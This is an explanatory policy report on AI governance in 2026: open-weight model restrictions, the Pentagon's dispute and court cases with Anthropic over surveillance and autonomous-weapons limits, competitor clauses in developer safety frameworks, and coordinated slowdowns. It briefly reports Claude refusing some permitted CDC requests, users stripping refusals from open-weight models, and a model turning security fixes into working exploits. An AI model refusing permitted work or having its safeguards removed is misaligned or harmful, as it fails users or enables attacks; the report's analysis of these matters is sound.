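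The White House had accused China of stealing from Anthropic, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta*. Moonshot denied the charge. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Graphistry had earlier suggested that GLM-5.2 might be a distilled copy of OpenAI and Anthropic models. Z.ai did not comment. The version of the industry letter that Microsoft published accepts that unlawful copying is a legitimate concern but asks for targeted legal remedies instead of sweeping limits on distillation.

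Limits on chips and distillation would work mainly by lengthening the lag. The testing rule could be mild or severe, depending on what it requires. If a model only has to refuse harmful requests in its original form, most developers could comply. If its safeguards also have to survive users' attempts to remove them, a capable open model might never pass, and the rule would amount to a ban on the most dangerous open models. *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (Masnick, 2026) accused the company of wanting to ban everything that makes such models good.

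Masnick also pointed out that Anthropic has never released an open-weight model. It would gain customers if its cheapest competitors disappeared, and Amodei has had to deny that he is protecting the company's business. But almost everyone in the dispute had money at stake. None of the letter's original signatories sold access to a closed frontier model of its own, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and the startups wanted to keep a cheap supplier.

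OpenAI's position was the hardest to interpret. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, reported that shortly before OpenAI signed, its head of strategic futures, Dean Ball, had written that a world dominated by open-weight models could lead to "full AI communism". Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, asked whether the support was genuine.

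Moonshot also had commercial reasons to publish the weights. Demand for Kimi K3 overwhelmed Moonshot's computers within three days, and the company stopped taking new subscribers. Publishing the weights let other companies run the model on their own machines, which spread it much further than Moonshot could have alone. These interests are a reason to check each side's claims, but they do not show which side is right about the risk.

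An American ban on using Chinese models would have mostly affected people who were not misusing them. Startups would have had to find another supplier, while hackers abroad, and those at home who already had a copy, could have kept using the models. The ban would therefore hardly have raised the access floor, though it might have reduced average exposure if ordinary users moved to stricter products, and it might have cost Chinese developers some income.

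### Government action since July

The Trump administration was close to releasing an AI framework at the end of July, according to Forlini. In August the Office of Senator Schiff (2026) published a letter asking the administration to explain, within 30 days, how it decides that a model is dangerous enough to restrict its development, release or export, or who may use it. According to the letter, clear standards would preserve the incentive to build and use trusted American models while letting the government act quickly against real risks.

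Companies are still releasing open-weight models. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights in November, and Amazon published Ergo's on 1 December. The United States had therefore not stopped Amazon, one of its own companies, from releasing a highly capable open model.

The EU's AI Act excuses developers of open models from some documentation duties, unless the model is capable enough to pose what the law calls systemic risk. Developers of such models must assess and reduce that risk whether or not they publish the weights. The EU can fine companies that don't comply and keep their models off the European market, which gives a foreign developer with European customers a reason to comply before release.

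## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over permitted uses

Governments buy from AI developers as well as regulating them. Early in 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, demanded that Anthropic let it use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, and within days the Pentagon announced a deal with OpenAI instead. Unlike a hacker looking for a more permissive model, the Pentagon could state its demands openly and punish a supplier that refused.

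### The two exceptions

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the military were already looser than its terms for ordinary customers. They allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but had always barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

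In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. Officials told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions. The company agreed to drop most of them but kept two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered staff to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

*Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) gives a different reason for each exception. On surveillance, Amodei argued that the law had not caught up with AI. The government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. On weapons, he wrote that today's models are not reliable enough to select and attack targets without a human, though weapons that can do so might one day prove critical to national defence.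 A developer is well placed to judge its model's reliability but has no special authority on how much surveillance the law should permit.

Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do and had no technical means of enforcing the contract's two limits, so it was relying on the Pentagon to follow them.

### The deadline and the blacklist

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said he had many other vendors that had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he said, he would label it a "supply chain risk" or might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits. Amodei pointed out that Hegseth was treating Anthropic as a danger to national security in one threat and Claude as essential to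 it in the other.

Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic.

The formal notice that arrived on 4 March was much narrower. The Justice Department later told the court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. Negotiations were still under way. On the morning of 4 March, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the case for the label, emailed Amodei about the draft contract: "I think we are very close here."

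### What the rivals accepted

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal hours after the blacklisting. The deal allowed the military to use OpenAI's models for "all lawful purposes", a phrase some employees called deliberately ambiguous, according to The Next Web (2026). Sam Altman said the agreement still reflected OpenAI's prohibitions on domestic mass surveillance and its insistence that humans be responsible for the use of force.

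OpenAI's limit on weapons applied where law, regulation or Pentagon policy already required human control, so it added little to the Pentagon's existing rules. Anthropic wanted to rule out fully autonomous weapons for now, even if those rules allowed them. OpenAI also planned to run its models in the cloud, with its own safeguards and security-cleared staff involved. Amodei dismissed the arrangement as "safety theater" in a leaked internal memo, and he apologised for the memo's tone in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026). If OpenAI's safeguards work as described, they might give it more practical control than Anthropic had through a contract it couldn't monitor.

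The Next Web reported that hundreds of OpenAI and Google staff asked their employers in an open letter to back Anthropic. Within days, OpenAI revised its agreement. AiNews' *Pentagon Labels Anthropic a Supply-Chain Risk as OpenAI Revises Defense AI Deal* attributes the change to the dispute over surveillance safeguards. The new wording barred intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including with commercially purchased data. This addressed Amodei's example, although the word "intentional" leaves room for information the military collects by accident.

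xAI reportedly accepted the "all lawful uses" standard for classified work in February, before the deadline. Google reportedly agreed in April to "any lawful government purpose". Its contract is reported to state that its AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but to give Google no right to veto lawful operations. Google thus kept a version of both limits as a statement of intent, while xAI appears to have asked for less.

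Not all of the rivals settled on the loosest terms available. OpenAI's surveillance clause became stricter after it won the deal, when its staff and the public could see what it had agreed to. But all three rivals accepted that the Pentagon may do anything lawful unless the contract says otherwise in terms the Pentagon accepts, a principle Anthropic rejected.

### Who should decide what the military may do

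The Pentagon said it would not let a vendor "insert itself into the chain of command" by restricting lawful uses (Fortune, 2026). Voters can remove a president, and Congress can change the law, but neither can easily overrule a company's terms of service. A commander also needs to know before an operation whether the software will do what is asked of it. Michael said Anthropic had suggested in December that officials could call the company in real time to request an exception, which would work poorly in a war.

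Officials had two other incidents in mind. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic helped fix the problem. In January 2026 an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about Claude's use in an overseas operation, reportedly the capture of Venezuela's president. Michael took the question as a sign that Anthropic might disable its software. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use, and the government did not dispute this in court.

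In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the Pentagon and decline its business, but argues that a supplier creates "operational uncertainty" if it reserves control over lawful uses of a product the military depends on. This objection is strongest once the military has built Claude into its systems, because a supplier's refusal then disrupts work already under way.

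Anthropic agreed that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions, but replied that "lawful" is a weak safeguard where the law has gaps. Few people can challenge surveillance in court if they don't know about it, and the officials who want to use a tool are also the first to judge whether the use is legal. Amodei noted that government purchases of data had drawn opposition from both parties, and Congress could close that gap in the law. Until it does, a contract that allows "all lawful purposes" also allows uses that fall within the gap.

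Refusing to supply a product for one purpose is also different from vetoing that purpose. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations, three days after telling the company that he had many other vendors. If he could replace Claude, the Pentagon could do whatever it considered lawful without Anthropic. Anthropic had repeatedly offered to help it switch to another vendor.

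### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic challenged the measures in two courts because the Pentagon had used two laws to exclude it.

| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, on military procurement | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Risk covered | An "adversary" sabotaging or subverting a system | "Any person" manipulating a product to deny its function |
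| Early ruling | Judge blocked the measures on 26 March | Court refused to suspend the exclusion on 8 April |
| Main ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the Pentagon by 2–1, 25 September |

In California, Judge Rita Lin also ruled on the orders that Trump and Hegseth had posted online, finding that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for criticising it in public. The Pentagon had praised Claude for two years under the same restrictions, and nobody in the record mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute reached the press. Anthropic has no access to models once the Pentagon has installed them, although Michael had warned in his memo that the company could disable Claude in the middle of an operation. By the time of the ruling, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

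Lin's order left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) stresses the difference between rejecting a supplier's terms and punishing the supplier outside the contract.

The appeals court in Washington disagreed about the Pentagon's motive and the risk. It accepted that Anthropic's advocacy was protected speech but found that the Pentagon had acted because the company refused an essential contract term, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic might be unable to alter an installed model, but it shapes each new version through training, and the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". The majority considered good intentions irrelevant because the 2018 law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why". It left the president and the defense secretary to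 balance the risks, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside the words around it in the law, such as "sabotage", and concluded that it meant deliberate subversion. In her view, Congress did not have in mind a contractor that openly enforces the limits in its contract.

Her reading seems closer to the ordinary sense of a supply chain attack, but the majority's reading is the law for now. The technology trade group CCIA argues in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves other contractors less certain about what might count as a risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of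 bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to agree because it has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending on 20 November.

### What the buyer and the suppliers gained and lost

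The Pentagon found suppliers with looser terms almost immediately, but replacing Claude was slower. It gave its own offices 180 days to remove the model. ARY News' *Pentagon designates Anthropic a supply chain risk* reports, citing a source, that the military was using Claude for operations in Iran when the designation took effect. Anthropic offered to keep supplying Claude at nominal cost during the changeover.

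National Review's *No, the D.C. Circuit Did Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic* says that after Lin's order in March, the administration reportedly let government staff and contractors keep using Claude. According to news reports that Lin cites, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, began deploying Anthropic's Mythos within weeks of its announcement in April. The Pentagon may have lost little capability, partly because the government never fully stopped using Anthropic's models. The government's continued interest in them also suggests that rivals' products were not perfect substitutes.

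Under pressure during the negotiations, Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions, but it kept the last two even after OpenAI had taken a deal. Losing the contract would have cost Anthropic at most about $100 million a year. The company told the court that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", so with the blacklist, refusing could cost at least 20 times as much as losing the contract alone.

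That estimate comes from a company with a reason to emphasise its losses, and the March injunction limited the damage. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic because they were worried about the label, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for a Food and Drug Administration contract. The government replied that Anthropic's revenue had grown in the spring, but Lin gave this little weight because the injunction was already in force. Standing firm also brought Anthropic some benefits, with Claude briefly topping Apple's US chart of free apps after the dispute became public.

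OpenAI gained a large customer but came into conflict with some of its own staff. In March, employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) lists them among Anthropic's supporters.

### A large customer that wants fewer limits

California could make carmakers build cleaner cars because they didn't want to lose its market. Hegseth's January order uses the Pentagon's buying power in a similar way, but it requires suppliers to remove restrictions instead of adding safeguards. Terms for other customers need not change, because a developer can easily write separate terms for one customer. Anthropic had done so for years, and neither its looser military terms nor OpenAI's deal required any change to the products the public uses.

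Because the Pentagon had several capable suppliers, Anthropic's refusal could not keep AI out of the uses it objected to. The refusal could delay those uses, and it drew enough attention to the terms that a rival tightened its own. If every leading developer had insisted on the same two limits, the Pentagon would have had to negotiate, settle for a weaker model or run an open-weight one.

The Pentagon could also have tried to coerce developers if they had all refused its terms. Henderson warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between agreeing to the secretary's demands and risking the label. A customer with this power can lower suppliers' standards even when no developer is permissive, and the Pentagon could threaten to use the Defense Production Act whether or not it had another supplier. A legal limit set by Congress would bind the Pentagon whichever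 model it bought, and would also address its objection that a private company should not set the rules.

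## Safety policies that allow a developer to match a laxer rival

The Pentagon pressed its suppliers to drop their limits, and most of them gave it much of what it wanted. A developer can also loosen its safeguards because a rival has weaker ones, without pressure from any customer. Several developers have stated in advance when they might do this.

A safety framework is usually a set of if-then rules. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, has a "High" threshold for biology and chemistry, which a model reaches if it can give novices meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools available in 2021. OpenAI then needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before it can release the model. A competitor clause lets a developer relax the safeguards its own rule requires if a rival's equally dangerous model has weaker ones.

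### What the clauses allow

OpenAI introduced its clause in April 2025, and it drew criticism at once, according to Fortune (2025). The clause applies if another leading developer has a model that reaches one of OpenAI's thresholds but lacks comparable safeguards. OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" this. It may then lower its safeguards for that type of risk, but only under three conditions:

- The change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
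- OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change.
- OpenAI's safeguards stay more protective than the rival's, and it shares information to support this claim.

The last condition still allows a large reduction if the rival is very lax. In the worked example with ten developers, nine let through 1% of harmful requests and one lets through 90%. Suppose a strict firm with a tenth of the market relaxes until it lets through 80%, which keeps it stricter than the lax firm. The share of harmful requests that succeed across the market rises by

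0.1 × (1 − f) × (80% − 1%)

where *f* is the fraction of the strict firms' misusers who switch to the lax firm. The increase is 7.9 percentage points if none switch and 5.3 if a third do. To keep it below half a point, about 94% would have to switch. The promise not to raise the overall risk is therefore much more demanding than the promise to stay ahead of the rival, but OpenAI does not define a "meaningful" increase.

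Rivals' models can also influence OpenAI's decisions less visibly. When the company's Safety Advisory Group, a panel of its leaders, judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, one factor it considers is the risk that other companies' models already create. OpenAI promises to announce any reduction in its requirements, but it doesn't promise to disclose when a rival's model was only a factor in the panel's decision that safeguards were sufficient.

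By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of these measured risk relative to competitors, explicitly or implicitly. The table shows the six frameworks as of that month.

| Developer | How rivals' models could affect its safeguards |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | It may lower them if a rival has a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards |
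| Anthropic | It might lower them if another developer passes a danger threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | It may adjust its security if public models of similar ability have weaker security |
| Meta | It treats a model as critical only if a catastrophe would not happen without that particular model |
| Microsoft | It considers how much a model adds to existing tools, including open-weight models |
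| Amazon | It considers how much a model adds to public research and tools, which might include other models |

Google DeepMind went further in February 2025, writing that whether it adopted the framework's measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It removed that sentence in September but still argued that certain measures have much less social value unless the whole industry adopts them. This is plausible for measures against theft, since a thief who wants a powerful model can steal the least protected one. It is much less plausible for measures against accidents, which harm the users of whichever product fails.

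Under Meta's test, two companies that release equally dangerous models could each conclude that their own model was not critical, because the other company's model might enable the same catastrophe. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear how Meta applies the test in practice.

Other industries also compare risks, but usually to hold newcomers to the existing standard. European transport regulation, for example, has a principle that a new system must be at least as safe overall as the best existing ones. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it cut safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers.

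### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". Its example was a clearly bad actor developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, in a situation where AI could help stop it. Even then, Anthropic would loosen the restrictions only in consultation with government authorities.

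In October 2024 the company replaced this with a much broader clause. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if a rival had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards, even if the rival did not threaten imminent catastrophe. Anthropic reasoned that lowering its safeguards in such a case would add little to the risk. In return, it promised to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act.

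Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. If those measures were not ready, Anthropic would have to pause unless it could use the exception.

Anthropic removed this implied promise in Version 3.0, in February 2026. It now keeps two lists, one of measures it plans to take whatever its rivals do and another of measures it recommends for the whole industry. It aspires to follow the industry-wide measures but says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

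The lists differ little on today's best-understood danger, which is people with basic technical training trying to make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its existing protections against this even if every rival drops theirs, and it expects these protections to meet its recommendation for the industry.

The lists differ for more capable models. If a model could replace the rare experts needed to design a new biological weapon, Anthropic plans to extend its existing protections to more kinds of use. It recommends a stricter standard for the industry, under which even a well-funded team would be unlikely to get reliable help from the model or cause a catastrophe by stealing it.

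Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite. Tests often couldn't show whether a model had passed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade others that the danger was real. The political climate had turned against regulation. And a single company might be unable to build the strongest safeguards on its own. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security able to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

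Anthropic could have technically kept its promise by defining the future safeguards so loosely that it could easily meet them. It argued that this would have undermined the purpose of the policy. In the new version, Anthropic is more candid about what it will do, but outsiders can no longer hold it to the old promise.

### Who would set the pace

In the new policy, Anthropic also argues that if one developer paused to improve safety while others carried on without strong protections, those with the weakest protections "would set the pace". It says the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public.

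This differs from the argument about misuse, in which a refusal achieves little because the misuser goes elsewhere. Here, Anthropic is worried about losing its influence. That would be a real loss if the company is more careful than the developers who would overtake it and uses its lead to make them more careful. But Anthropic's revenue depends on staying near the front, so it has a strong interest in believing that both conditions hold.

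Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, acknowledges that the feared situation "has not yet arisen" but calls it likely enough to prepare for. Anthropic thus gave up its promise partly because rivals might become lax, before it believed they had forced it to. This resembles a race to the bottom, although the promise concerned future models and Anthropic kept its existing safeguards.

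Version 3.4 was still the current version on 2 December 2026, according to Anthropic (2026).

### The three scenarios in version 3.4

Appendix A of the policy sets out what Anthropic will do in response to its competitors. Two of the appendix's three scenarios concern "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as those that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that have probably helped to double the pace of AI progress.

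| Scenario | What Anthropic must know | What it promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is in the lead | It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | A strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, with delays if needed for as long as it has a significant lead |
| Competitors have strong safety measures | There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can show that catastrophic risk is contained | To match or exceed their overall protection, with delays if needed |
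| A competitor has a better safeguard | There is strong evidence that the safeguard is a significant improvement and that Anthropic could introduce it at similar or lower cost | A significant effort to match it, but not necessarily any delay |

The second and third scenarios can only raise Anthropic's safeguards. The first commits the company to a high standard while it is ahead, but that promise lapses once a rival catches up, however careless the rival is. The appendix contains no promise to delay if a competitor with weak safeguards is close behind, which is when a careful developer would be under the most pressure.

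The new policy also changes what happens when Anthropic doesn't know enough about its rivals. The 2025 version applied the strict rule unless Anthropic concluded that a rival was lax, so the default was to keep the safeguards when it was unsure. Under the appendix, the strict promises apply only if Anthropic has good evidence that it is well ahead or that all its relevant rivals are careful. Anthropic expects that in many cases it won't have enough information to tell, and the decision is then left to its own judgement.

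Anthropic's policy keeps some checks on such decisions. The company publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. If it judges that the risk from the whole industry is high, and justifies going ahead partly by pointing to other companies' models, the report must compare the abilities and safeguards of Anthropic's models with those of the other companies' models and explain how the comparison affected the decision. The report must also describe what Anthropic did to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the comparison played a major part in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must approve the report along with the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy.

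Anthropic is also free to pause when the appendix doesn't require it. The company made this explicit in April 2026, after readers found the first version of the rewrite unclear.

### Whether a developer can judge its rivals

Williams and colleagues explain in their critique that, to use a competitor clause properly, a developer must first establish that the rival's model has passed a danger threshold, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that lowering its own would not meaningfully increase the total risk. If a developer is right 80% of the time about each, and its mistakes are independent, it is right about all three only 51% of the time.

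It is difficult for a company to judge whether even its own models need stronger protections. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added such protections without having established that the model needed them. A company knows less about a rival's model and may have to rely on published test results, which can be incomplete, exaggerated or based on different methods.

Safeguards are also hard to compare from outside. Companies keep some of them secret, and different techniques can work equally well. A developer may also overrate its own safeguards and underrate a competitor's, especially if concluding that the competitor is lax would save it money. Williams and colleagues found that none of the frameworks explained how the company would deal with these problems.

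The third judgement depends on how people respond, including whether misusers know about the lax model and can easily switch to it.

Even perfect judgements would not rule out the sudden race to the bottom or the slow "boiling frog" decline that Williams and colleagues warn about. If each of nine firms added just under half a percentage point to the success rate of harmful requests, the rate would rise by almost 4.5 points, though no firm would have made a change it considered meaningful.

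The clauses could also reinforce each other. Once a large company relaxes its safeguards in response to a small rival, other companies can cite a much better-known example to justify relaxing their own. OpenAI's third condition offers some protection against a permanent decline, because if the lax rival later improves, OpenAI would have to improve as well to remain more protective.

Williams and colleagues accept that the idea has some intuitive appeal, because a safeguard that doesn't make the world safer wastes time and money. A company that pays for it may also fall behind in what Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI policy, called in 2024 a "high-stakes, global technology race". This is the strongest argument for the clauses, but it holds only if the safeguard is nearly useless, which is the hardest thing to show.

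Strict safeguards can also help a company commercially. A reputation for safety helps attract customers, partners and staff, and a company that already meets a high standard is ready if the law later requires it.

Lowering safeguards also carries a legal risk. A company that identified a danger, protected against it and then removed the protection would struggle to convince a court that the harm was unforeseeable. Williams and colleagues compare the situation to that of a worker who was exposed to asbestos at five mines, any two of which would have been enough to cause the disease. Each mine could argue that the worker would have fallen ill without its asbestos, but courts in some places would still hold all five liable. A court might treat AI companies the same way if several of their models contributed to one person's injury.

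### Whether anyone has used a clause

No developer appears to have publicly lowered its safeguards under a competitor clause. This is fairly good evidence that OpenAI hasn't used its clause, because it promised to announce any such change. It is weaker evidence for companies whose policies compare their models with what is already available, because such a company could decide from the start that its model needs no extra protection and would then have no reduction to announce.

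OpenAI arguably had grounds to use its clause in 2026. Its High threshold for cybersecurity covers models that automate the discovery and exploitation of important software flaws. GLM-5.3, the Chinese open-weight model that turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks, may well meet that definition, and users can remove its refusals.

OpenAI instead added safeguards. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company slowed its work in August, after a security incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face and early signs that its new model, Astra, might have reached the top danger level for cybersecurity. OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run of that kind on hold. It also expanded its monitoring, which it estimated would add about 20% to the computing cost of the monitored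 activity.

In September OpenAI concluded that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" threshold. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, reaching it required stronger safeguards under the same framework that contains the competitor clause. OpenAI has said it will develop the framework further, so the clause may change.

This is only partial evidence that OpenAI would resist matching a lax rival. Many of the new measures were meant to stop its own models from causing harm during training and testing, and a lax competitor gives a company no reason to accept such accidents. Astra was also probably more capable than the open-weight models available at the time, so people seeking to misuse it could not have got the same help from those models.

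Anthropic also slowed down. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). Holding back a release is a smaller step than stopping development, because the company can keep training models and using them internally. Still, both companies accepted some delay without waiting for every rival to do the same. They were already among the leaders, which probably made a short delay easier to tolerate.

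### Legal minimums

A law can limit how far developers lower their safety standards to match each other. Anthropic notes that California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act have started to require leading developers to publish frameworks for assessing and managing catastrophic risks. Signing the EU code is voluntary, but it helps companies meet mandatory duties in the AI Act.

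OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet California's law and the EU code, and keeps it separate from its Preparedness Framework. The risks it covers include a model materially contributing to an incident that kills more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. If the remaining risk is above an acceptable level, OpenAI will not deploy the model without further safeguards. The framework's rules for accepting risk make no exception for cases where a rival is laxer.

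OpenAI still largely decides what level of risk is acceptable. Laws of this kind make it harder for a company to have no policy or to keep its policy secret, but the company still chooses most of the safeguards. These laws can also lead companies to keep two sets of commitments. Anthropic, too, has a compliance document separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. A company can then weaken its voluntary policy without changing the document it wrote for regulators, and competition from a lax rival could lower the voluntary standard toward the legal one.

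The EU code doesn't settle whether a developer may measure itself against its competitors. Williams and colleagues think it allows this for security against theft, at least when the comparison is with open-weight models, because a thief gains little by stealing a model if anyone can download a comparable one. They are less sure it allows the same reasoning for safeguards against misuse and accidents.

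Anthropic would prefer outside bodies to decide which developers have to argue that their models are safe and whether those arguments are good enough. Companies that gain from calling each other lax would then no longer judge their rivals. Anthropic also wants countries to agree on similar standards of evidence, to avoid a race to the bottom between governments. It suggests that, until then, auditors and standards bodies could review developers voluntarily.

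### Agreeing to slow down

Developers could also try to slow down together. Fortune (2026) reports that in June 2026 Anthropic supported a pause in AI development, but only if several well-funded developers at or near the frontier, in more than one country, stopped under the same conditions. It argued that a pause by one company would only change who was in the lead. Each developer would also have to verify that the others had stopped. Anthropic warned that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos" and that whoever secretly continued could take the lead, according to Quartz.

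OpenAI argued instead that week that democratic governments should ultimately set the rules and that no single company should decide the pace of AI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The two positions are compatible, since governments could organise the joint pause that Anthropic described. But both give a company a reason to continue until somebody else acts.

Amodei called for a slower pace in September, in an essay whose proposals he summarised in a sequel. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, lists three steps:

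- Companies should let outside evaluators work inside them, with access similar to an employee's.
- Democratic governments and the industry should work together to control the pace of development.
- The United States should seek agreement with China on AI safety while keeping its limits on exports.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its rivals. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on 29 September, covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. Amodei writes that the accord called for steps similar to his first one. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, critically summarized its terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

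In November OpenAI also began to admit outside evaluators. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the organisations that will examine the company's models' behaviour, safeguards and monitoring. OpenAI may be following another developer to a higher standard, which Amodei calls a "race to the top". It may also be responding to the accord or to its own security problems.

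Amodei describes one way such a race can work. When new employees join Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates do this. This is his own account, and the approach probably works better for practices that are easy to adopt, such as admitting a few evaluators, than for a long pause.

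### The antitrust problem

AI developers that agree with each other to slow down may violate antitrust law, which generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they sell, because customers then pay more or get worse products. An agreement to release models more slowly could look like such a limit even if its purpose was safety.

On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, which now makes Grok. They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting an AI slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

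Public statements in favour of a slowdown are not necessarily an agreement, since each leader might hold the same view independently. It is harder to tell independent views from an agreement when companies announce what they will do if others do the same. Anthropic has done this by promising to match careful competitors. The promise is meant to raise safety, but a plaintiff could try to present it as an invitation to coordinate.

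Governments could reduce this uncertainty without exempting AI companies from antitrust law. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, reported that most antitrust experts who answered its question opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. A law that required every developer to slow down would avoid most of the problem, because the companies would be obeying a rule instead of agreeing with each other to slow down.

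### The federal bills

Anthropic's first attempt at such a law, a draft federal bill, leaked in October. Safety campaigners complained that it would make a dangerous model harder to stop. The company promised to revise it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

The draft would also have overridden many state laws. Because of this, Mowshowitz (2026) judged in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that it was not clearly better than passing nothing. A national rule raises the legal minimum only if it is stricter than the rules it replaces. The national rule from the Marquette case, for example, undid state limits on credit card interest.

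Amodei's November essay outlined a tougher law that would require companies to assess risks, submit to tests and audits, and admit outside evaluators. The law would also set speed limits to keep AI systems from fully taking over the development of their successors, and slow progress at the frontier more generally. Anthropic plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

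*The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the AI policy publication Transformer, compares three major proposals that members of Congress had put forward by 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

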